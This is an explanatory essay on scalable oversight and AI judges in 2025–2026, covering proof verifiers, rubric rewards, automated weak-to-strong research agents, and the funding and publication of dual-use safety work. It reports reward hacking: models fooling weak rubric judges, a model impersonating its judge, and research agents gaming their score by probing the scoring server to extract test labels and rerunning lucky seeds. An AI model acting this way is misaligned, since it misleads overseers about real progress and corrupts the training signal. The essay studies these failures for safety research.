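As the proofs improved, people took longer to find the remaining errors. Shao and colleagues therefore had the verifier review each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the complaints. A proof received the grade given by its harshest reviews if enough of them held up, and it counted as correct if no complaint held up. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human grading.

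For the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the result is stronger evidence than the HealthBench scores because it doesn't depend on the judge that trained the model. But the study mainly compares the model with other developers' models, so it is unclear how much of its skill came from the verifiers and how much from the base model or the extra computation.

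### OpenAI's olympiad model and the "universal verifier"

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the same olympiad. Three of the researchers behind it, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, discussed it in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Wei said the team was first excited by "progress on hard-to-verify tasks". The team chose not to use Lean, a formal proof language, because they wanted methods that would work outside mathematics. Wei thought informal reasoning covers much more of the world than anything people can formalize. Hsu hoped to use the techniques for non-verifiable tasks to improve ChatGPT and OpenAI's agents.

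They said they wanted a more capable general-purpose model, but some of what they reported would interest a safety researcher. Brown and Hsu said that they couldn't grade the proofs themselves. OpenAI hired former olympiad medalists to do it, three for each proof, and the three agreed on every verdict. The model couldn't solve the sixth problem and said that it had no answer. Brown contrasted this with earlier models, whose convincing but wrong answers had forced mathematicians to hunt for errors. Wei called the style of the proofs "a little atrocious", because the team had put little effort into readability. A year earlier, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI had developed prover-verifier games mainly to make solutions easy to check.

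Brown said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about its techniques, so outsiders had to guess what they were. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) records some early theories, including that OpenAI had generated a very good rubric for each problem. The Information then published "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon". According to secondhand accounts of the article, a universal verifier is a language model that checks and grades another model's answers by researching them in various sources. If so, its advantage over the model in training would come from extra information and computation.

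No known source links the design to the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' games, although the name suggests a connection. As reported, the design also lacks the games' main feature, a prover that sometimes tries to fool the verifier. One reader thought it sounded closer to prover-estimator debate, and another thought it would be underwhelming if it was just a language model acting as a judge.

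The olympiad result is also limited evidence about hard-to-verify tasks. The Decoder counts the competition as a verifiable task. Experts agree on whether a proof is valid, and in principle someone could translate it into a formal language for a program to check, whereas a heating plan has no comparable standard. Later mathematical results in which a formal checker approved the proof are even weaker evidence about AI judges, because the checker decided whether the proof was valid.

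### What the designs kept and what they dropped

The table compares the newer designs with recursive reward modeling, debate and prover-verifier games.

| Part of the safety proposals | Rubric rewards | Kimi K2 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier judgments in place of a hard one | One verdict per criterion, or one rating guided by all of them | Comparing two answers using several rubrics | Checking a reported flaw instead of finding it |
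| A person as the final judge | People may write the reference answer or checklist, but an AI model judges | People supply examples and some rubrics, but K2 judges | Experts grade at first, and nobody does in the last two rounds |
| An opponent rewarded for exposing errors | None | None | A verifier rewarded for accurate reviews, not for winning |
| Practice on answers written to deceive | None | None for the critic, but it has rules against known tricks | None, though the verifier trains on the writer's newest mistakes |

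DeepSeek's design is the closest to recursive reward modeling. Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Shao and colleagues apply the same idea to evaluation itself, arguing that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In both designs, one model helps evaluate another, and someone first has to make sure the helper is reliable.

The main difference is when people are involved. In recursive reward modeling, a person keeps rating the work during training, and so has a chance to notice when the report writer learns a new way to mislead. In the newer designs, people contribute mostly before reinforcement learning begins, through reference answers, example grades or lists of rules, so their judgment doesn't adapt as the model finds new ways to score well.

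*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric method to Constitutional AI, a 2022 safety method from Anthropic meant to make a model less harmful by training it to follow a fixed set of written principles. Rubrics replaced those general principles with criteria for each question. The other designs resemble debate or recursive reward modeling, but that doesn't establish that their developers borrowed from either.

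These developers had reasons to keep the parts of oversight that make a model perform better. The meta-verifier is one such part, because invented flaws don't help a model fix its proof. Adding an opponent or practice on deceptive answers takes computation and helps only if the model would otherwise learn to fool its judge.

### Learning to please the grader

Models learned to fool the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, as in that paper) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers using the same checklists.

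Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent new progress was false. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over time. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 31.6%.

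The judges made three kinds of error, about equally often. They gave credit for criteria that an answer only partly met, as with the bicarbonate calculation. They also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, and for text on the right topic that didn't make the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

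The checklist itself may also be incomplete, which a better judge doesn't solve. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three outside models to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The outside models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they had the checklist, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

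About 90% of the weight in these checklists rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer includes than every way an answer can be wrong. Leike and colleagues had the same worry about the list of things their helpers check. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the pitfall criteria did not change the score, perhaps because a model's mistakes are hard to predict.

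Safety criteria can fail in the same way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider. A model can meet it by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer, without assessing the risk.

The second result also casts doubt on gains measured with checklists. HealthBench scores rose with the strong judge, but judges without a checklist rated the answers worse than before. It is unclear which measure is more accurate, because both rely on AI judges and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each kind of training only once. Having physicians compare the answers without a checklist could help settle the question.

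*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. After 600 steps, all eight of its attempts received full marks on 41% of the questions. Some of those marks may have been deserved, but when every attempt gets the same rubric score, training can't use that score to tell which was best. Similarly, a model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic wrote comments impersonating the judge.

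### Repairs and newer results

Models can still learn from these rewards despite grader exploitation. But some models improve even when trained on meaningless rewards, so better performance alone doesn't show that a checklist helped. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) controlled for this. A model wrote criteria for its own reasoning and was rewarded for meeting them, not for correct answers. Its reasoning improved steadily. When the researchers replaced the rubric scores with random numbers, its reasoning didn't improve and at one point suddenly got worse.

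Training on checklists doesn't always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment with 402 instruction-following prompts in which the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter. The judging cost about $12. However, the researchers used the same questions to choose the best version of the model and to measure its improvement, which probably exaggerates the gain.

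Rubrics can also help on tasks with a known answer, by penalizing bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone. Training is also becoming more efficient. The method in *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* focuses on criteria that the model never meets or that the overall reward discourages. It matched earlier rubric methods in medicine and science with about half as many training steps.

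Several projects from 2026 try to make the rewards harder to exploit:

- **Changing the checklist.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the checklist at each step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed set of criteria.
- **Attacking the checklist first.** *RubricArmor* (2026) uses an adversarial process to find and repair weaknesses before training starts.
- **Planting a known bias.** Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately give the judge a bias. They can then see when the model begins to exploit it, and whether an AI agent reading the training logs can detect this.
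- **Knowing when to stop.** Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the checklist in view, then measure how likely it would be to write them without it. The difference shrinks while the model is learning to do what the checklist asks. With a weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the outside judges' scores peaked, although the reward was still rising.

Attacks on the checklist and tests with a biased judge restore some of what the performance-driven designs had dropped. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt these methods, because a model that exploits its grader wastes training and gives customers worse answers. That reason is weaker when customers don't notice the failure. For example, K2's critic penalizes hedging because hedges can seem uninformative, but a user who receives a confident, well-written report can't easily tell that the model was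 uncertain.

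## 2026: AI agents do weak-to-strong research themselves

People designed the rubrics and verifiers of 2025, even when AI models applied them. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents could take over some of the design work. They gave the agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which Burns and colleagues had posed in 2023. The study came from Anthropic, and its authors included Jan Leike, who had helped propose recursive reward modeling in 2018.

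The problem suited automation because a single number, performance gap recovered (PGR), measures progress. Wen and colleagues report it on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of as a percentage.

### Nine agents and a score

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. Each worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with code for training models, and shared its findings and programs with the others. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion. Both models are openly available and small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

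The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap. The agents could see the questions and use the weak teacher, but Wen and colleagues had removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. An agent tested a method by sending the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Some test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, and the rest came from two other collections.

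Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. After five more days, or 800 hours of combined work by the nine agents, the agents reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the two people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also request scores as often as they liked, so they were using the test set to choose methods, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. A method chosen through a long search usually scores higher on the questions used to choose it than it would on new ones.

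People also still shaped the search. They gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached not quite three times the human score. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. Without one, they tended to test an idea with a small experiment before starting a full training run.

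### How the best methods use a weak teacher

The best method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored 0.93. It relies heavily on signals inside the student:

1. The method shows the student each pair of answers in both orders and searches its internal activity for a signal that reverses when the order does. Such a signal may track which answer is better, and finding it takes no labels.
2. Nothing in the signal shows which of its two ends means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees more often with the weak teacher.
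3. The student trains briefly on the teacher's labels, mostly on pairs where the teacher and the signal agree.
4. The method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and moves toward those that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent.

The last step scores each change on 200 unlabeled pairs, taking the average of

score = (1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

Here p₁ is the student's probability that report A is better when A comes first, and p₂ is its probability that B is better when B comes first. A student that gives A 90% and B 10% in both orders scores 0.8. A student that gives 90% to whichever report comes first is inconsistent and scores 0.16. However, a student that always rates the longer report higher is consistent, so this step can't correct that bias, and the earlier steps have to point the student toward quality.

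A second method, which scored 0.78, treats the teacher's label as evidence of uncertain quality. Suppose the student initially gives report A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher prefers B. From the overall pattern of labels, the method estimates that on questions like this the teacher picks B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. Bayes' rule then gives

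P(A is better) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 70%

The student therefore trains toward A despite the teacher's label. If the teacher's figures were 10% and 90%, the result would be 31%, and the student would train toward B. After training on the corrected labels, the student helps produce a new estimate of the teacher's reliability, and the cycle runs once more.

A much simpler method trained the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident in, then on all the labels at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68, about three times the best human result.

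Both of the more elaborate methods improve on the teacher by relying heavily on the student's own judgments. This is appropriate when the teacher is wrong for lack of skill. But the teacher stands in for people, who may disagree with a model because they want something else. If council officers rank schools by how soon each boiler will fail, and the model strongly favours ranking by payback time, the second method could treat the officers' preference as noise. As in the 2023 experiments, a high PGR would not reveal this.

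### What carried over

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks, judging solutions to math and programming problems. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker on code.

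Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which answers people found helpful. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. When the base model had to choose between two answers in a single word, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect the problem was how they asked, since they never let the model reason before choosing. Anthropic calls the method it tried in production the agents' most effective, but the study gives that method a score of 0.78, so the top-scoring method apparently remains untested at this scale.

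The agents also gamed the score, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- **Shortcuts in the data.** On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models were more often correct.
- **Running the programs.** Agents wrote tests for the code and read off which solutions passed.
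- **Lucky runs.** An agent trained many students that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
- **Extracting the answers.** An agent changed its prediction on one test question, left the others alone and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct label.

Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such tricks. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely low, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues used chat preferences for the main search because that task was harder to game. The shortcuts on math and code also worked on the test questions from other sources, so a good score on unfamiliar questions does not prove that a method is sound.

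Some of these tricks count as cheating only because the experiment stands in for work that no test can check. Wen and colleagues therefore disallowed having agents write and run tests to label programs, though a company that wanted correct labels would be glad to have them do so.

### A judge for problems without answers

Wen and colleagues write that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision "would unlock bootstrapping on broader non-outcome-gradable problems". A problem is outcome-gradable if its result can be scored, as PGR scores a training method. Anthropic's example of something harder is Claude's ability to scope a research project, which means deciding what to cover and how much to attempt.

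In rough outline, agents would first find a training method on tasks with known answers, using performance gap recovered (PGR) to measure whether it works. People would then label some research plans as well or poorly scoped, with some mistakes. A strong model would be trained on these labels using the method and, if the method generalizes, would judge plans better than the people did. Its verdicts would become the reward for training better research agents, which could look for better methods.

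This loop resembles iterated amplification, with a learned judge in place of the person who splits up questions. Its weak point is the move from the first task to the second, because nobody can calculate PGR for research plans without knowing which plans are good. Developers would have to trust a method because it had worked elsewhere, and the results on code and on Sonnet 4 are a reason for caution about that.

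Nothing in the loop is specific to alignment. A model that can judge whether a project is well scoped could help a team trying to make training cheaper as much as a team studying deception. For either team, it would improve on existing methods rather than only match them.

### Whether alignment research gains more

Anthropic says the step matters because alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a reason for this by sorting research according to how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they interpret experiments and test predictions. In conceptual research, they rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing, and people have a weak record of reaching agreement that way.

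Capabilities research has plenty of the first kind and some of the second. Carlsmith puts much alignment research in the second, including the original weak-to-strong experiments. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying new threats or deciding whether a safety plan would work. His examples include the papers that first proposed amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, since nobody could test those ideas properly when they appeared.

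Carlsmith's distinction supports an argument that better oversight favors safety, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. A better judge helps most with work that can't be checked in other ways. If alignment research has more of this work than capabilities research does, a better judge should speed up alignment research more.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20% of capabilities research and 60% of alignment research is hard to grade. Suppose also that agents do gradable work ten times faster than people, and that the rest goes at human speed until a judge for it exists.

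| What agents can do | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Only the work that is easy to grade | 3.6 times | 1.6 times |
| All of it, with a judge that works everywhere | 10 times | 10 times |
| All the capabilities work, but only a third of alignment's hard part | 10 times | 2.2 times |

In the second row, the judge makes alignment research 6.4 times faster than in the first row and capabilities research only 2.8 times faster, so it helps alignment more, as expected from the argument. But the first row comes earlier, and at that stage automation speeds up capabilities research more because so much of it already has a score. Alignment only catches up once the judge is available.

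Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect that order. A capabilities team can train a model, run a benchmark and adjust. An alignment team wants to know whether the model will do something harmful once people rely on it, which can't be safely tested directly. The team has to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what they imply. The April study avoided this difficulty by choosing an alignment problem where results could be scored numerically.

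The third row describes a judge that works on the fuzzy parts of capabilities research but on few of the fuzzy parts of alignment research. This case reverses the conclusion, and it is plausible. Suppose agents write ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe, and all ten rest on the same theory of how models form their characters. A judge might assess every paper correctly and still leave people far too confident, because one mistake in the theory would undermine all ten. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods can handle such shared assumptions. They also expect agents eventually to invent their own measures of alignment, in which case a flaw in one measure would affect all the research that relied on it.

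Carlsmith proposes automating the testable part of alignment research first and using it to improve the judges. To learn which forms of oversight deserve trust, researchers could, for example, keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could recover them with the model's help. Such tests are harder to run for conceptual work, where few answers are known, though Carlsmith notes that philosophers agree more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true.

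He also accepts that a better judge helps both fields. He writes that scalable oversight is "clearly central to capabilities research as well" and that companies will need it for product designs, business strategies and new cancer treatments. This somewhat reassures him, because companies will work on the problem whether or not safety researchers do. But the solution may arrive too late, and mistakes in alignment can do more harm. A capabilities team can start again after a failed training run, but a team that wrongly declares a dangerous model safe may not get another chance.

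Like Christiano, Carlsmith thinks safety researchers add relatively little to companies' work on capabilities. This argument is less persuasive for a system that can judge research in general, because companies have not yet built one despite all their spending.

Whether safety or capabilities research gains more therefore depends on which fuzzy tasks the judge handles well, and the April study did not test any. A useful experiment would train a judge with one of the agents' methods and have it predict the outcomes of finished safety and capabilities projects that are too recent to be in the model's training data.

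### Ten failures with benchmarks

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents problems that are easier to define. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattering users, giving in to jailbreaks and hiding uncertainty. For each behavior, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method they tried got about half an hour of training on one chip.

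Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much a method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing one narrow symptom. When Chen and colleagues gave a team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks a model, the team's method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened it by 12% on another.

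The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behavior. They beat the ideas of 28 safety researchers, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing them tested, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance.

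Anthropic's claim that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong. An appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the study, reports that general knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases and grade-school math scores in seven. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. The methods passed anyway because the check used only a few hundred questions and could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

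Even so, this work is much easier to call safety research than the April study. The researchers named each failure in advance and showed that it became less common. They also tried to avoid measuring missing skill by rejecting any benchmark on which the original model scored below 5%. The deception benchmark compares a model's answers under pressure with its stated beliefs when there is no pressure, so learning more facts would not by itself raise the score. The methods also caused small losses in capability, which make them even easier to classify as safety research but less competitive.

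The tradeoff was clearer in a week-long run that tackled ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48. The higher-scoring method was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Few customers would want such a model, even though a company could easily label it safe.

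Some of the ten fixes would also improve a product, such as training a model not to make claims that its sources don't support. In another experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to fix an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. If results like this extend beyond the ten measured failures, they would make alignment cheaper, as Christiano asked for in 2017, and leave developers more money for everything else.

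The safety label fits the fixes better than it fits the system that found them. Anthropic has released the program that runs the agents, and a developer could replace its safety benchmarks with tests of coding or planning. The agents might make faster progress on those tests than on safety. Chen and colleagues warn that serious alignment failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, so testing each attempted fix would take far longer than half an hour, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

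## 2023 to 2026: how dual-use oversight research is counted, funded and published

Anthropic's research agents would operate the same way whether people called the research safety or capabilities work. But the label matters to a company that has promised to spend part of its computing power on safety, a funder choosing between projects, and a laboratory deciding whether to publish.

### Counting toward a promise

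In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, mainly by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated 20% of "the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

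Leike told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that this covered all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, plus everything it had ordered. The promise was therefore for a fixed amount, which would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the figure had to be large enough to show OpenAI was serious, but small enough that the company could still train leading models. He thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment combined.

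The yearly amount was unclear even inside the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose the computing power secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and OpenAI's total capacity doubled annually. OpenAI could then do 1,500 units over four years. If the team got 20% of the original 100 each year, it would receive 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. At 5% a year, it would receive 20 units, or 1.3%.

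The team apparently got much less than it expected. Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never got close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the sources' account. When OpenAI then disbanded the team, more than three of the four years remained, so it could in principle still have kept its promise.

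It could also say that the promise was never to one team. The announcement mentioned contributions from "many teams", and Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that another team might scale up Superalignment's methods and use much of the computing power. In July 2024, Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter in which five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. NDTV (2024) reported the company's answer that it would, along with a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. By then the description of the pledge had changed:

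| Who described it | 20% of what | For what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Computing power secured so far, to be used over four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| Five senators, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | Research on AI safety |
| Altman, August 2024 | "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the whole company |

Altman's version is much easier to satisfy because "safety efforts" could include both the new team's work and OpenAI's existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. In 2023, OpenAI had described the team's work as additional to that product safety work.

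### Would a better reward model count?

OpenAI did not say directly whether training better reward models would count, but its 2023 statements suggest that research on reward models for hard-to-verify tasks would. The announcement listed scalable oversight, as a source of a training signal, first among the methods for aligning an automated researcher. Leike also wanted to improve that signal by using more computation, for instance by having a critic write many critiques and keeping the best.

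An ordinary reward model for ChatGPT probably would not count. Leike told Filan that the work of improving RLHF for products had moved to other teams and involved more than a hundred people, while Superalignment worked on problems that models did not yet pose.

The difficult case is a reward model that starts in the first category and ends up in a product. Suppose the Superalignment team invents a way to judge long research reports, and a product team uses it to train its next report-writing model. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected teams to contribute "from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment", so it could arguably count the whole training run, including the computation that makes the model better at writing reports.

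An invented budget shows how much a company's safety share depends on which work it counts as safety. The company uses 1,000 units of computation in a year. The last column gives its safety share if it counts that row and every row above it.

| Work | Units | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and tests for hidden goals | 20 | 2% |
| Research on oversight methods | 20 | 4% |
| Running the critics and reward model that score the report writer | 60 | 10% |
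| The rest of the report writer's training | 150 | 25% |
| Everything else | 750 | |

The same runs could put the company far below a 20% target or above it, depending on how they are counted. Counting only what oversight adds seems fairer. If training the writer with an ordinary reward model would have taken 160 units instead of 210, oversight added 50, and the safety share is 9%. But this method gives the company the most credit for safety where oversight adds the most capability. If no ordinary reward model could have trained a useful writer, there would be no smaller run to compare with, so all 210 units would count as extra and the share would return to 25%.

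*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports how much extra computation OpenAI said its new monitoring required. This figure is easy to confuse with OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI kept that pledge. Monitoring is easier to count as safety spending than a reward model is, as long as developers use it to catch bad behavior and don't train on its outputs.

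### What funders say they are buying

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside research on oversight through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for tests of how well reward models judge research advice, which has no single correct answer. Applicants who build such a test should show that its scores are "uncorrelated from the broader progress driven by verifiable RL and compute scaling". AISI also wants sets of realistic alignment problems on which larger models do only as well as smaller ones, or worse.

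These requests apply the correlation test to new benchmarks, but they don't limit what a developer can do with the result. Suppose a grantee builds a test of research advice on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, and someone later trains a reward model that does very well on it. A company could use that reward model to train AI agents to do research of any kind. The project would have met AISI's requirement because ordinary training wasn't teaching the skill, which is also why the reward model could be an advance in capability.

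In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau explains how AISI's alignment team chooses topics. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The team breaks it into claims, finds which lack support, and funds theory, datasets, evaluations and methods that could supply it. For a model trained by debate, one claim is that the debaters are honest at equilibrium, and another is that training has reached that equilibrium. A further claim concerns use over time, because each answer from a research assistant might look reasonable while the assistant steadily led people away from a direction it knew to be promising.

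This is a good way to tie a grant to a specific failure, but Pfau's talk doesn't cover whether a project might also make models more capable. The claims differ a lot in this respect. A proof that honest debaters win does little for a company that only wants better reports, while evidence that training has reached equilibrium could be more useful to it. One threat to that second claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behavior during training so that training can't reinforce it. A technique that prevents this would strengthen the safety case and could also help a company get the full performance it was training for.

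AI companies, the main private funders in Leike's account, have a commercial reason to want capability gains. He told Filan that RLHF had made models much more valuable and had therefore made this kind of research more attractive to invest in. By contrast, Christiano's small private fund in 2017 had asked for work that advanced alignment more than AI in general.

Leike expected the field as a whole to automate running experiments, and thought alignment teams should work on automating the harder choices, such as which experiments would improve oversight. He also thought that if AI helped alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment would gain more because fewer people worked on it.

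The effect of AI speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 10 people work on alignment and 100 on capabilities. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the ratio is still 1 to 10. If each field instead gains 1,000 AI agents that work as well as people, the totals are 1,010 and 1,100, and the gap almost disappears. But this requires giving alignment agents as much computing power as capabilities agents get. Once agents do most of the research, how a company divides its computing power largely determines how much work gets done in each field, so a pledge of computing power matters more than the number of people on the safety team.

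### Whether to publish

In 2023, OpenAI planned to share the results of its superalignment work broadly and to help make other companies' models safe. By 2025, some people in the safety community argued that scalable oversight made up a large part of the safety research at AI companies, and that it was useful enough for capabilities that the companies probably didn't want to publish it by default.

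This is an inference from incentives, and the public record is mixed. OpenAI's olympiad team said little about how it had trained its model, but DeepSeek published the reward formula for its proof writer, Google DeepMind published its debate experiments, and Anthropic released the program that runs its research agents. Outsiders can't tell how many results companies keep back or whether the published methods are their best.

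The case for publishing a safety method is that it protects only the users of models trained with it. In the earlier invented example, training on ratings given after a debate made reports both more accurate and more honest about known problems. If the company keeps the method secret, its rivals' reports will continue to hide problems. Publishing would let rivals fix this, but it would also help them produce better estimates, and they may use the method for more dangerous tasks.

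Publishing a method speeds up a rival less if the rival could already match the method's accuracy, because it would then gain mainly honesty. If a rival can copy the better estimates without the better disclosure, publication could speed up AI while doing little for safety. Methods in which a single change produces both improvements are therefore better candidates for publication than methods whose safety features are easy to remove.

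Secrecy also makes it harder to know whether a method works. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that solving superintelligence alignment includes providing evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety communities. A company can hardly do that with a method outsiders can't examine. Independent researchers may also work on outdated models and techniques, and their findings may not apply to the newest systems. Leike saw one benefit in laboratories working separately, since they avoid groupthink and are more skeptical of one another's results, though this skepticism requires access to those results.

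A company may also call a result too dangerous to publish when it mainly wants to keep a commercial advantage. A company mainly worried about danger should still be willing to describe failures and show the method to safety researchers who don't train competing models.

Several proposals fall between full publication and secrecy. In one, a trusted intermediary would examine results and decide which details companies can safely share with each other. In another, a network of researchers at different organizations would share freely among themselves and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. In the strictest, alignment researchers would discuss nearly all their ideas only in private.

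An intermediary would have to know what each company can already do, which companies would be reluctant to reveal, because the same result might help one company catch up and put another ahead. A network would not need a central decision-maker, but it would depend on its members' promises. Those could be hard to keep, because a researcher who learns a better way to train a judge can't easily avoid using it when helping an employer with the next model. The intermediary could start with material that is easier to separate from capabilities work, such as examples of judges being fooled, and leave complete training recipes for later.

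In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment at OpenAI, under rules on publication and disclosure. Similar rules could let an intermediary examine an oversight method before deciding who else should see it, though OpenAI's arrangement doesn't transfer methods to rivals.

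### How to record work with two effects

The simplest record labels each project as either safety or capabilities. Anyone can add up the totals, and a promise such as OpenAI's requires some total. But a small change in definition can move a whole training run from one category to the other, as in the invented budget. A single label also encourages companies to call a run safety work in public reports, even if their own product teams would have paid for it anyway.

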